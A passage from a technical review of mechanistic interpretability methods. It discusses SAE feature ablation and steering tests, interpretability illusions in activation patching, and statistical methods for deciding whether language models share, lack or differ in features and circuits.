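where Δ*L*₁ is the rise in loss where the labelled token comes next, Δ*L*₂ is the rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A label had causal support if *S* was above 1.96 and Δ*L*₁ was positive. The controls were features from the same layer with similar activity but other labels, tested on the same token.

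Ablation supported the label for 45% of the selected features and 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore evidence about what a feature does, but ablation did not support the label for more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test.

The test can miss features that have an effect, so those features may still do something. As a positive control, the researchers ablated directions chosen by gradient to influence the labelled token. In Pythia-410M these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test isn't validated for that model. In Pythia-160M the test detected 90% of them and supported 40% of ordinary features. The 90% probably overstates how well the test detects ordinary features, because a direction chosen for its effect on a token should be easier to detect.

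Steering, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels, and 70% had support from at least one of the two interventions. A team that counts support from either intervention has two chances to succeed, so it should say in advance which one it will use to judge the labels.

In another experiment in the same preprint, the researchers fitted a linear map between the activations of models A and B, disturbed A at one position, used the map to apply the disturbance to B, and compared the changes in output. They had first accepted any map that predicted B's activations well or came with a high CKA, a popular similarity score for two whole sets of activations. This rule accepted 12 of 20 null cases in Pythia, because CKA doesn't depend on the map and so stays the same when the map is randomly rotated. The intervention test rejected every null and accepted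 the genuine map in all four configurations. That is encouraging for tests across models, but the maps covered whole layers, not single features.

### Matches that never become active

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested SAE features on a toy network whose true features were known. The network compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, and matched each of the 22 features to its nearest decoder direction. A match counted as "causally inert" if the SAE feature was never active in 500 samples that contained the true feature, because ablating it would then change nothing.

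According to the abstract, between 9% and 77% of the features that passed a cosine bar of 0.90 were inert. The 9% comes from the good SAE, where two of 22 features were inert. The 77% comes from the degraded SAE, where 17 of 22 were inert, but that count includes features whose match fell below the bar, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure, three of the 18 features that passed the bar in the degraded SAE were inert (17%), as were two of 22 in the good SAE, the same as before.

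All five inert matches in the repeat had the same cause. The toy network represented some pairs of features as opposite directions to save space, and the SAE learned only one direction for each pair. Because the SAE's encoder only lets positive values through, its feature was active for one member of the pair and never for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so the member that never activated the SAE feature still scored above 0.98. A rule that doesn't count opposite directions as a match would have rejected all five.

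Ablating these five features had exactly zero effect, but pushing along their directions with a negative sign worked very well. In one case, it moved the intended output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. An earlier version of Bal's code pushed in the positive direction and measured no effect, so the plan should specify the sign as well as the dose.

Bal also tested 83 hand-written concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven concepts matched a feature above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those features was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate for real models.

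### Single-token features and the choice of SAE

Single-token features are active on only one word and its variants, so ablating a feature for "shall" should lower the model's score for "shall". In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE type. Each control was a random feature from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than ablating controls did.

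"Necessary" is a strong word for this result because the test compares groups, so a layer can pass even if many of its features do nothing. Some effects were also small. With one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) dropped by an average of 0.006 in the first quarter of layers and 0.182 in the last. The larger drop cuts the odds of the token by about 17%.

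The comparison between types of SAE matters more for universality. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in nine of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs, but in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. Cho and colleagues also found that, in the predictions made from the same layer alone, a token stayed within twice its previous rank after the ablation for 91% of GemmaScope features and 68% of BatchTopK features. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the SAEs.

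With a third collection, LlamaScope, the figure was 96–98%, which suggests that other features in the layer made up for the loss. The LlamaScope results in the paper's main table come from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, where no other SAE type was tested, so the difference could come from the SAEs or from the models. The abstract nevertheless presents this, too, as a comparison on the same base model.

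If a team used one type of SAE on the source model and another on the target, it could find a causal difference even between two identical networks. The team should train both SAEs with the same recipe and, if resources allow, repeat the test with a second type of SAE.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also produce the predicted effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens in activation patching, where researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they store an activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation probably matters for recalling the city. Patching whole sets of components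 is a way to test circuits, but researchers can also patch a single direction *v*:

*h*₂ → *h*₂ + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*v*

Here *h*₂ is the activation on the second input, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the values along *v* on the two inputs.

Suppose that *v* is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles, *v* = (*u* + *w*)/√2. The direction *u* is disconnected. Its value differs between the inputs by Δ, but the later layers ignore it. The direction *w* is dormant. It has the same value on both inputs, but the later layers would respond if it changed. Then *p*₁ − *p*₂ = Δ/√2, and the patch adds

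(Δ/√2)*v* = (Δ/2)*u* + (Δ/2)*w*.

Patching *v* changes the answer only through its *w* part. It looks as though *v* carries information that the model uses, but the information in *u* goes unused and *w* carries none. Patching the two parts separately can expose this. Patching *u* alone has no effect because the later layers ignore it, and patching *w* alone has no effect because its value is the same on both inputs.

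Makelov and colleagues found the pattern in a real language model, in a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that changed the answer, and found one in a layer that researchers had previously judged almost irrelevant to the task. They found similar cases in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it. When they searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, they found a direction that further experiments confirmed, so the method isn't always misleading.

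Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the observed cases to how the experiments were trained and evaluated. The disagreement is partly about whether *u* and *w* are unrelated. The same mathematics also applies if both directions carry the feature and normally cancel out, in which case patching one of them reveals something true about the model. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely, because these pairs would have to exist in nearly every layer between two communicating components.

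The danger is smaller for a matched SAE feature, since SAE training doesn't choose directions for their effect on the output. It grows if the team searches the target model for any direction that gives the predicted effect, so the team should choose the target feature by its match score alone before intervening. Steering needs extra care because it pushes activations to values that ordinary text may never produce.

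### When an ablation does nothing

The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't use a feature because removing it doesn't change the output. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which normally do little but take over when researchers ablate another component. The output then stays almost the same even though the model had been relying on the ablated component.

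Backups especially complicate comparisons between models. Suppose the target model has a backup for its legal-language feature and the source model does not. The two features could play the same role in normal use, but ablating them would impair only the source model. To catch this, a team can measure the effect right after the ablated layer, before later components can compensate. It can also ablate the feature together with its likely substitutes, or steer with the feature. None of these checks is conclusive, because nobody can list every possible backup.

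### Disclosing the assumptions, and what it costs

Every causal test therefore relies on identification assumptions, which is what economists call the conditions under which a measured effect supports a particular causal claim. The test's result doesn't check these assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability papers disclose them. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy behind it. In a numbered section, they would list their assumptions and say how they tested each one or what finding would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

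Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, a single coder examined ten selected papers and found that none had a section dedicated to assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. The second audit also found no such section in 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because its two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would hardly reveal a section of the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on how far the papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26). The case for disclosure depends more on the argument than on these counts.

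For the legal-language feature, a disclosure might look like this:

| Assumption | What would count against it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE feature is a suitable unit | Another SAE for the same model gives a different effect | One more SAE per model |
| The intervention doesn't wake a dormant pathway | The effect disappears at activation levels seen in ordinary text | A second round of interventions |
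| No other component compensates | The effect grows when the team also ablates similar features | Joint ablations |
| Loss on legal text reflects the feature's job | The text that the model writes changes in some other way | A second outcome measure |

Testing all four would take a lot of compute. With 20 held-out models, the first row alone would require training 20 more SAEs. Each new test also gives the team another result to choose from, unless they state in the plan which results can overturn the verdict.

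Lin and Liu consider three objections. The first is that some researchers see interpretability as engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rule covers only papers that make causal claims, though this gives authors a reason to describe the same result in vaguer terms. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they answer that it commits nobody to a particular theory of causation. The third is that the sections could turn into boilerplate, which they accept, and they want reviewers to check the substance. That may be the hardest part to enforce, because the proposal lets authors state what would count against an assumption instead of testing it, and writing a sentence takes much less work than training 20 SAEs.

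## Deciding whether two models share a circuit

A circuit has several components and connections, so "the same circuit" can mean at least three things. Two models might use the same components, have components with the same roles connected in the same way, or run the same algorithm. Anyone who claims that a circuit is universal has to specify which of these they mean.

A standard test case is indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. In the published account of how GPT-2 small does this, some attention heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer those heads away from the repeated name.

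### Components, roles and algorithms

To compare components, a team usually lists each circuit's edges, which are the connections along which one component reads what another has written. It then computes the Jaccard index of the two sets of edges *A* and *B*:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard index, *J*, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit has ten edges, another has eight, and they have six in common, there are 12 distinct edges and *J* is 6/12 = 0.5.

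Two circuits can have a low index just because they differ in size. If a circuit with 10 edges lies entirely inside one with 30, *J* is only 0.33. Circuits can also overlap by chance. Two random circuits that each keep a share *f* of a model's edges have an expected index of about *f*/(2 − *f*), which is 0.02 if they keep 4% of the edges and 0.20 if they keep a third.

A bigger problem is that heads, like units, have no natural order, so heads with the same number don't correspond across seeds. The index works for two circuits in one model, but a team comparing seeds has to pair up the heads first. Choosing the best pairing raises the index even for unrelated circuits, so the null baseline must also be computed with the best pairing.

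Comparing heads by role avoids relying on their numbering. A team defines each role by a measurement, such as "attends to the repeated name and, when ablated, makes the model more likely to repeat it", and finds the heads that fit in each model. It then cuts the connections between roles one at a time. The score is the share of the source circuit's connections whose removal has the predicted effect in the target model. The preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit through training and across several sizes of Pythia. They found that the algorithm stayed stable while individual components changed.

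Different computations can fit the same role if the role is broad enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite work by Franco and colleagues, which found that a head that copies the name can carry entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates while keeping the same role.

To test whether two models use the same algorithm, a team writes the algorithm as a small program. For each model, the team changes corresponding steps in the model and the program, then checks whether the model responds as the program does. The change is usually an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that takes the new values from a run on another input, called the donor.

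For example, suppose a recurrent network reads bits one at a time and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It reads the base sequence 101 and, separately, the donor sequence 100. The team copies the values of some hidden units from the donor run into the base run, then feeds the network three more bits, 010. Without the swap, the network should output "odd", because 101010 contains three 1s. If the copied units carry the parity, it should now output "even", because 100010 contains two. A program that stores one bit and flips it at every 1 makes the same prediction. The share of swaps on which the program and the network agree is the interchange accuracy.

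This accuracy depends on which swaps the team makes. Asiaee compressed a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and compared the result with the original. With one compression method, the two agreed on 98% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 56% when the chance was 50%. The accuracy also depends on how the team maps the program's steps onto the model's activations. A 2025 study described by Bayat Makou and colleagues listed all candidate explanations for small networks trained on logical functions and found that several algorithms could fit the same network. The choice of program also determines how coarse the claim is, which was the main issue in the dispute over modular addition.

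### How many components carry the answer

*Same behavior, different mechanism* uses interchange interventions to compare models without pairing their components. The success rate μ of a set *S* of components is the share of swaps that produce the answer expected given the donor. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ.

The researchers computed every success rate exactly for 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units and trained on the parity task above. All 30 had perfect accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, the circuit size was two for ten networks, three for nineteen, and four for one.

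They then examined OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in seed. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from a donor prompt, which repeated the other name and so called for the other answer. For each model, they tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tried every pair of the 144 heads.

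| Model | Success rate, best two heads | Success rate, best three heads | Circuit size at 0.9 | Circuit size at 0.95 | Layers of the smallest set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
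| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

The five seed models agree at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.95 two of them need a third head, so a modest difference in success rate becomes a difference of a whole head. The rates are exact for these 2,048 prompt pairs, but other prompts would give slightly different ones. Seed 343's rate of 0.905 is within one standard error (about 0.006) of the 0.9 threshold, so it could need three heads instead of two on new prompts. The difference at 0.95 is less likely to change, because the best pairs of heads for seeds 21 and 81 are clearly above that threshold and those for seeds 49 and 343 are far below it. OpenAI's model isn't part of the comparison between seeds, since OpenAI trained it separately.

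In every seed model, one of the two heads is in layer 8 and the other is one or two layers later. The equal counts and similar layers hint that the heads have similar roles but don't prove it.

Circuit size is the fewest heads that must be swapped to change the answer, not the number that take part in the task. In OpenAI's model, the smallest sufficient set is three of the four S-inhibition heads. The heads that copy the name aren't in it, presumably because the S-inhibition heads' output determines which name they avoid copying.

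### Certifying a success rate one trial at a time

Researchers who audit a large model can't tabulate every success rate, so they estimate the rates from a limited number of interventions. They usually run one batch of prompts and check whether any candidate set exceeds the threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The method accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is.

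Sequential certification is an anytime-valid alternative. The most efficient version in Asiaee's paper works like a series of bets against the possibility that the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a set of heads has a success rate above 0.9. The team starts with an imaginary dollar, and after each trial it multiplies its money by

1 + λ(*Y* − 0.9),

where *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate were exactly 0.9, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bet would be fair. If the rate were lower, the team would lose money on average.

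The probability of ever turning one dollar into 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the team stops. If the money reaches $20, the team can certify the claim with an error probability of at most 5%. With these bets, reaching $20 takes 62 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 12 to the number of successes needed. Asiaee's method adjusts λ using past results, and the guarantee still holds as long as the team sets each bet before it sees the next outcome.

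Asiaee applied this to five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned when the circuit's heads were given their normal activations. Certifying that the 13-head circuit scored at least 0.90 took 102 interventions, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method whose error bars depend only on the number of trials.

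A team may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided it weights the results to correct for this. Doing so can expose failures sooner, but in one of Asiaee's tests it raised the number of trials needed to certify a good score from 64 to 131.

All five circuits passed at both 0.90 and 0.95, so the certificate for one of them doesn't show that it is the model's only circuit for the task, or even the best description of it. Asiaee states that the method can certify a score for a chosen set of inputs and interventions, but can't certify that the score captures the mechanism.

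If a team has many candidate sets, it can split the dollar among them and add up the winnings. A claim that some pair of heads suffices needs only one pair to succeed, and each losing bet can lose only its share of the dollar. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying the evidence for all candidates took 5 to 143 times as many interventions as adding up the winnings.

### What it costs to certify a claim

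The cost of certification depends on how quickly the money can grow. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes this with the information distance *D*\*, which measures how easily an experiment can tell the true mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. In the betting picture, *D*\* is the average growth in the logarithm of the money per trial when the team chooses its interventions and bets as well as possible. To keep the error probability at or below α, the money has to reach 1/α, so on average a team needs at least

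log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials, using the natural logarithm. For the claim that at least one candidate set has a success rate above τ, the distance depends only on the best set's rate μ:

*D*\* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

When μ is close to τ, *D*\* shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap means the claim needs about four times as much data.

The number of interventions needed depends on how close the best pair of heads is to the threshold, as seeds 81 and 343 show. Both models answer at least 99.5% of prompts correctly and have a circuit size of two at the 0.9 threshold, so the claim that they need fewer than three heads is true by a margin of one head. For seed 81, μ is 0.975 and *D*\* is about 0.043, so the minimum at an error level of 5% is about 70 interventions. The method took a median of 391. For seed 343, μ is 0.905, the minimum is roughly 20,000,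 and the median was 72,728, which is 186 times the median for seed 81.

If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. The preprint gives an example of two networks, one with feedback loops and one that passes information in only one direction, that respond identically to every input at a particular delay. Tests of inputs and outputs at that delay cannot tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

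The researchers then audited seven instruction-tuned language models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on indirect-object identification, naming capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small candidate sets of heads and ran a pilot to estimate the sets' success rates. Before the main test, they recorded claims of the form "at most *k* heads suffice at threshold τ", along with the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within a range they had expected to contain 80% of outcomes.

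The pass rate was high partly because the researchers registered only claims that the pilot supported and ran only tests they predicted would fit their budget. The result is good evidence that researchers can predict the resources needed to confirm a likely claim. It doesn't show that 220 circuits were shared between models, since each claim concerned a single model.

Showing that two models differ takes more work. One successful set shows that three heads suffice, but showing that two don't requires ruling out every pair. This took about 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model and task. All 118 claims that smaller sets don't suffice passed. For six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which gave an exact size. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to recall capitals, while the models with 0.5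 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

### One model can yield many circuits

A difference in edges between two models is harder to interpret, because discovery methods can find different circuits in the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients and select a small set of important edges. They ran these methods on 100 resampled data sets, in which some of the original examples appear several times and others not at all. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 across models and tasks.

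Newly generated data sets gave an average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Oddly, new data changed the circuits less than resampled data did, so 0.561 may overstate the usual variation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8.

Changing the method's settings could make a larger difference. On a task about later and earlier years, the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model under two configurations. Their index was 0.086, or three shared edges out of 35. If the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one, the index would still have been only about 0.36. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better.

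On the indirect-object task, the lowest index was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their experiments measure only instability.

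Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their models had to complete a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers used five sets of words: four grouped by frequency in the training data, and a mixed set as a control. They ran circuit discovery three times per set on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The discovery method removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the model's output.

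The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger, but circuits also differed between repeated runs on the same band. Edges that the method found for only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search method probably created the apparent specialisation, because when several edges can do the same job, small differences in the data decide which ones it removes.

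As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used ablations to confirm that six of them relied on different components for each rule. The same procedure detected the difference in those six models. It could still have missed small effects in Pythia, where an accuracy advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for the procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

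They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, as many studies do, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The extra connections, which the discovery method rejected, can make two different circuits score equally well.

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) report a more extreme case in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. In the version with 2.7 billion parameters, they identified 254 heads, about 5% of the total, that specialise in the start of a text. A second set of the same size, chosen for high activation, shared only 13 heads with the first, about as many as two random sets would share. Yet ablating the second set damaged predictions near the start of a text at least as much as ablating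 the specialists. A preregistered prediction that other measures would largely agree on the relevant heads also failed.

The two sets could be parts of the same circuit. A car stops if you remove either the fuel pump or the spark plugs, though both belong to the same engine. Interchange interventions could help by testing whether each set can carry the relevant information without the other.

Some searches give a unique answer. In each of the five GPT-2 seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads had a success rate above 0.9. The researchers tried every pair, so the result couldn't depend on the order in which an algorithm removed edges. Trying every combination is practical only when a very small set of heads is enough.

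### Measuring variation within a model first

Before a team claims that two models have different circuits, it should therefore measure how much the circuits differ when the model stays the same. For two models that differ only in seed, a comparison could run as follows:

1. **Fix the procedure.** The team chooses the discovery method, the range of reasonable settings and the rule for pairing heads across models. It sets a minimum accuracy for circuits, so that poor ones don't count.
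2. **Repeat the discovery.** It finds ten circuits in each model, using a fresh sample of prompts each time and the same mix of settings for both models.
3. **Compare the overlaps.** It computes the average Jaccard index for circuits from the same model and for circuits from different models. A structural difference counts only if the average between models is lower by a margin set in advance, such as 0.2.
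4. **Test the function.** It uses the head pairing to transfer each circuit to the other model, keeps only the transferred edges, and compares the accuracy with that of the model's own circuits.

If the average index is 0.56 within each model and 0.52 between them, the team has no good evidence of a difference, even though nearly half of the edges in a typical comparison don't match. If the average between models is 0.20, the circuits differ in structure under this procedure, but the models may still work in the same way. If a transferred circuit works almost as well as the target model's own, the difference in edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism. If it works badly, the head pairing could be wrong, so the team should first check that the pairing works on a copy of one model with its heads shuffled.

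Circuit size can also change as a single model trains. At the 0.95 threshold, the circuit in one of the five GPT-2 seed models grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A one-head gap between two seeds is therefore no larger than the change within that training run, and a team that measures only the final checkpoints could mistake a temporary fluctuation for a lasting difference. Measuring several late checkpoints of each model would show whether the gap persists.

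## What would show that a feature or circuit is absent

One good match in a new model shows that the feature is there, even if many earlier searches failed. A failed search shows that the feature is absent only if the search would have found it if it were there. Failing to find a lost earring after sweeping the whole floor is much stronger evidence that it isn't in the room than failing to see it at a glance.

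Registering a hypothesis doesn't ensure that a test could detect an effect. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into code, registered its hypotheses and found no effect for one of them. The researchers ruled out two measurement faults that could have hidden an effect. But they ran no positive control, so, as they point out, they don't know how large an effect their method could have detected.

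### What to fix before the search

For the invented legal-language feature, a plan for a claim of absence could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Search space | Single SAE features, and combinations of up to five, at three named layers |
| Budget | Five SAEs per layer with 16,000 features each, trained on text that includes a fixed share of legal documents |
| Allowed alignments | One rotation per layer, fitted on text without legal passages |
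| Positive control | 100 planted features, as rare and as weak as the legal feature is in the source model. The searches together must find at least 95 |
| Equivalence margin | Ablating the best candidate has less than 10% of the effect measured in the source model |

A claim that a feature is absent can only cover the space that was searched. Lin and Liu list "feature completeness" among the usual assumptions behind SAE research, meaning that the SAE captures every feature that affects what the model does. Any claim of absence based on an SAE needs this assumption, which fails if the dictionary is too small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark with 16,384 planted directions and dictionaries of 4,096 features. If each SAE feature can match only one direction, even a perfect result misses three quarters of the directions.

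The search space should also include combinations of features, because SAEs trained from different seeds can divide the same feature differently, and a search for single features would miss it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), such unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns, so the problem is probably smaller for features the model relies on.

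A feature can also look absent because the test allows too few kinds of alignment. McCann's SAEs, for example, failed on other seeds until the comparison allowed a rotation. But widening the search creates more chances for a false match, so the team has to recalibrate its threshold each time. Without a search budget, someone who believes in universality can always ask for another SAE, and a sceptic can stop after one small run.

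### Repeated failures and shared blind spots

Suppose a pipeline has a 30% chance of missing a feature that is present. If the errors in five searches are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. The probability that the feature is present after five failures also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If the team was 90% sure that the model had the feature, the failures lower that to about 2%, assuming the pipeline never reports a false match.

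Now suppose that the average miss rate is still 30%, but one feature in ten is a kind the pipeline never finds. The miss rate for the other features is then about 22%, which changes the calculation.

| Failed searches | Probability if failures are independent | Probability if one feature in ten is always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.10 |

The team that started 90% sure should still be 47% sure after five failed searches. More searches of the same kind will hardly change that figure.

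Blind spots of this kind do occur. In the single-author preprint *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs from independent starting weights on artificial data in which some features systematically occur together. None recovered the full set of true features. All reached the same kind of wrong solution, with nearly perfect reconstruction but median best cosines of only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 Plascencia required. Recovering a whole dictionary at that level is a strict standard, and the runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings. Even so, counting these as 200 independent failures would be badly misleading, because the runs all failed in the same way.

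Switching to another type of SAE may not help. When Korznikov and colleagues gave artificial features realistic frequencies, from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, all four types of SAE they tested recovered almost only the most common features. In a model trained mainly on code, a legal-language feature could easily be among the rare ones, and all four types would then tend to miss it.

A training objective can make a feature look absent from a model that has it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A crosscoder gives each feature one decoder direction per model, and earlier researchers had taken a direction of almost zero length to mean that the model lacked the feature. But the standard crosscoder penalises the length of these directions.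 If a feature contributes less to the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also reconstruct the feature in the base model from other directions, which makes the feature look exclusive to the chat model.

To check for this, Minder and colleagues took the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's activations and divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. Many of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features were also present in the base model. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising length largely avoided the error. Retraining the standard crosscoder from a new seed would not have removed the cause.

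Searches for circuits can share a bias too, because many of them rely on the same kind of score, called faithfulness. It measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers replace the signals outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four discovery methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. One reason is that replacing the outside signals also changes the inputs that the circuit receives. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the incorrect ranking reversed in 96. Their test of agreement also replaces outside signals, so it isn't a neutral standard, but the result shows that agreement between discovery methods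 can reflect a shared score.

The best remedy is to combine searches that are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, a team could train a simple classifier to recognise legal text from the activations. The team chooses the training examples, so the rarity of legal text in the SAE's training data doesn't affect the classifier.

### Measuring how often a search succeeds

The 30% miss rate is hypothetical, so a team has to measure its own. One way is to plant features by adding a random direction to the target model's activations whenever a chosen property appears in the text. The team then trains its SAEs on the altered activations and counts how many planted directions they recover. This tests the SAE and the matching rule, but not the causal test, because the model's later layers never learned to use the new directions. Fine-tuning the model to use a new feature would test the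 whole procedure, but it takes more work, and the team would have to verify that the training created the intended feature.

Published recovery rates vary too much for one study to borrow another's. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, when all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE found only three of 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. When the frequencies were realistic, even the TopK SAE missed more than half. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that SAEs don't generally recover all true features unless these are extremely sparse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that recovery on synthetic data changes with the settings and isn't evidence about rare features of language. The planted features should therefore resemble the missing one in frequency and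 strength.

As with match scores and causal tests, repeating the search on the source model is a useful positive control. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. If a typical feature has a 70% chance of disappearing when only the SAE's seed changes, failing to find it in another model is very weak evidence that it is absent there.

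The run that discovered a feature shouldn't count towards its recovery rate. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a modified crosscoder to look for features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Qwen3-8B lacks, and the reverse. They report that a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of three runs with the same settings. They only knew to look for it because the first run had found it, so its recovery rate is one in two.

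For circuits, the control can be a model whose circuit is already known. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six discovery methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Three related methods found 60% to 67% of the attention heads in the published circuit. Another found none and filled 12 of its 15 places with the model's feed-forward layers. The three related methods also had perfect scores on a patching test, so a perfect score didn't mean that they had found every head. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 small transformers with built-in circuits, and missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the methods' errors. These figures are shares of errors, not miss rates, but they mean that inferring a connection is absent because a method didn't find it risks the methods' most common kind of error.

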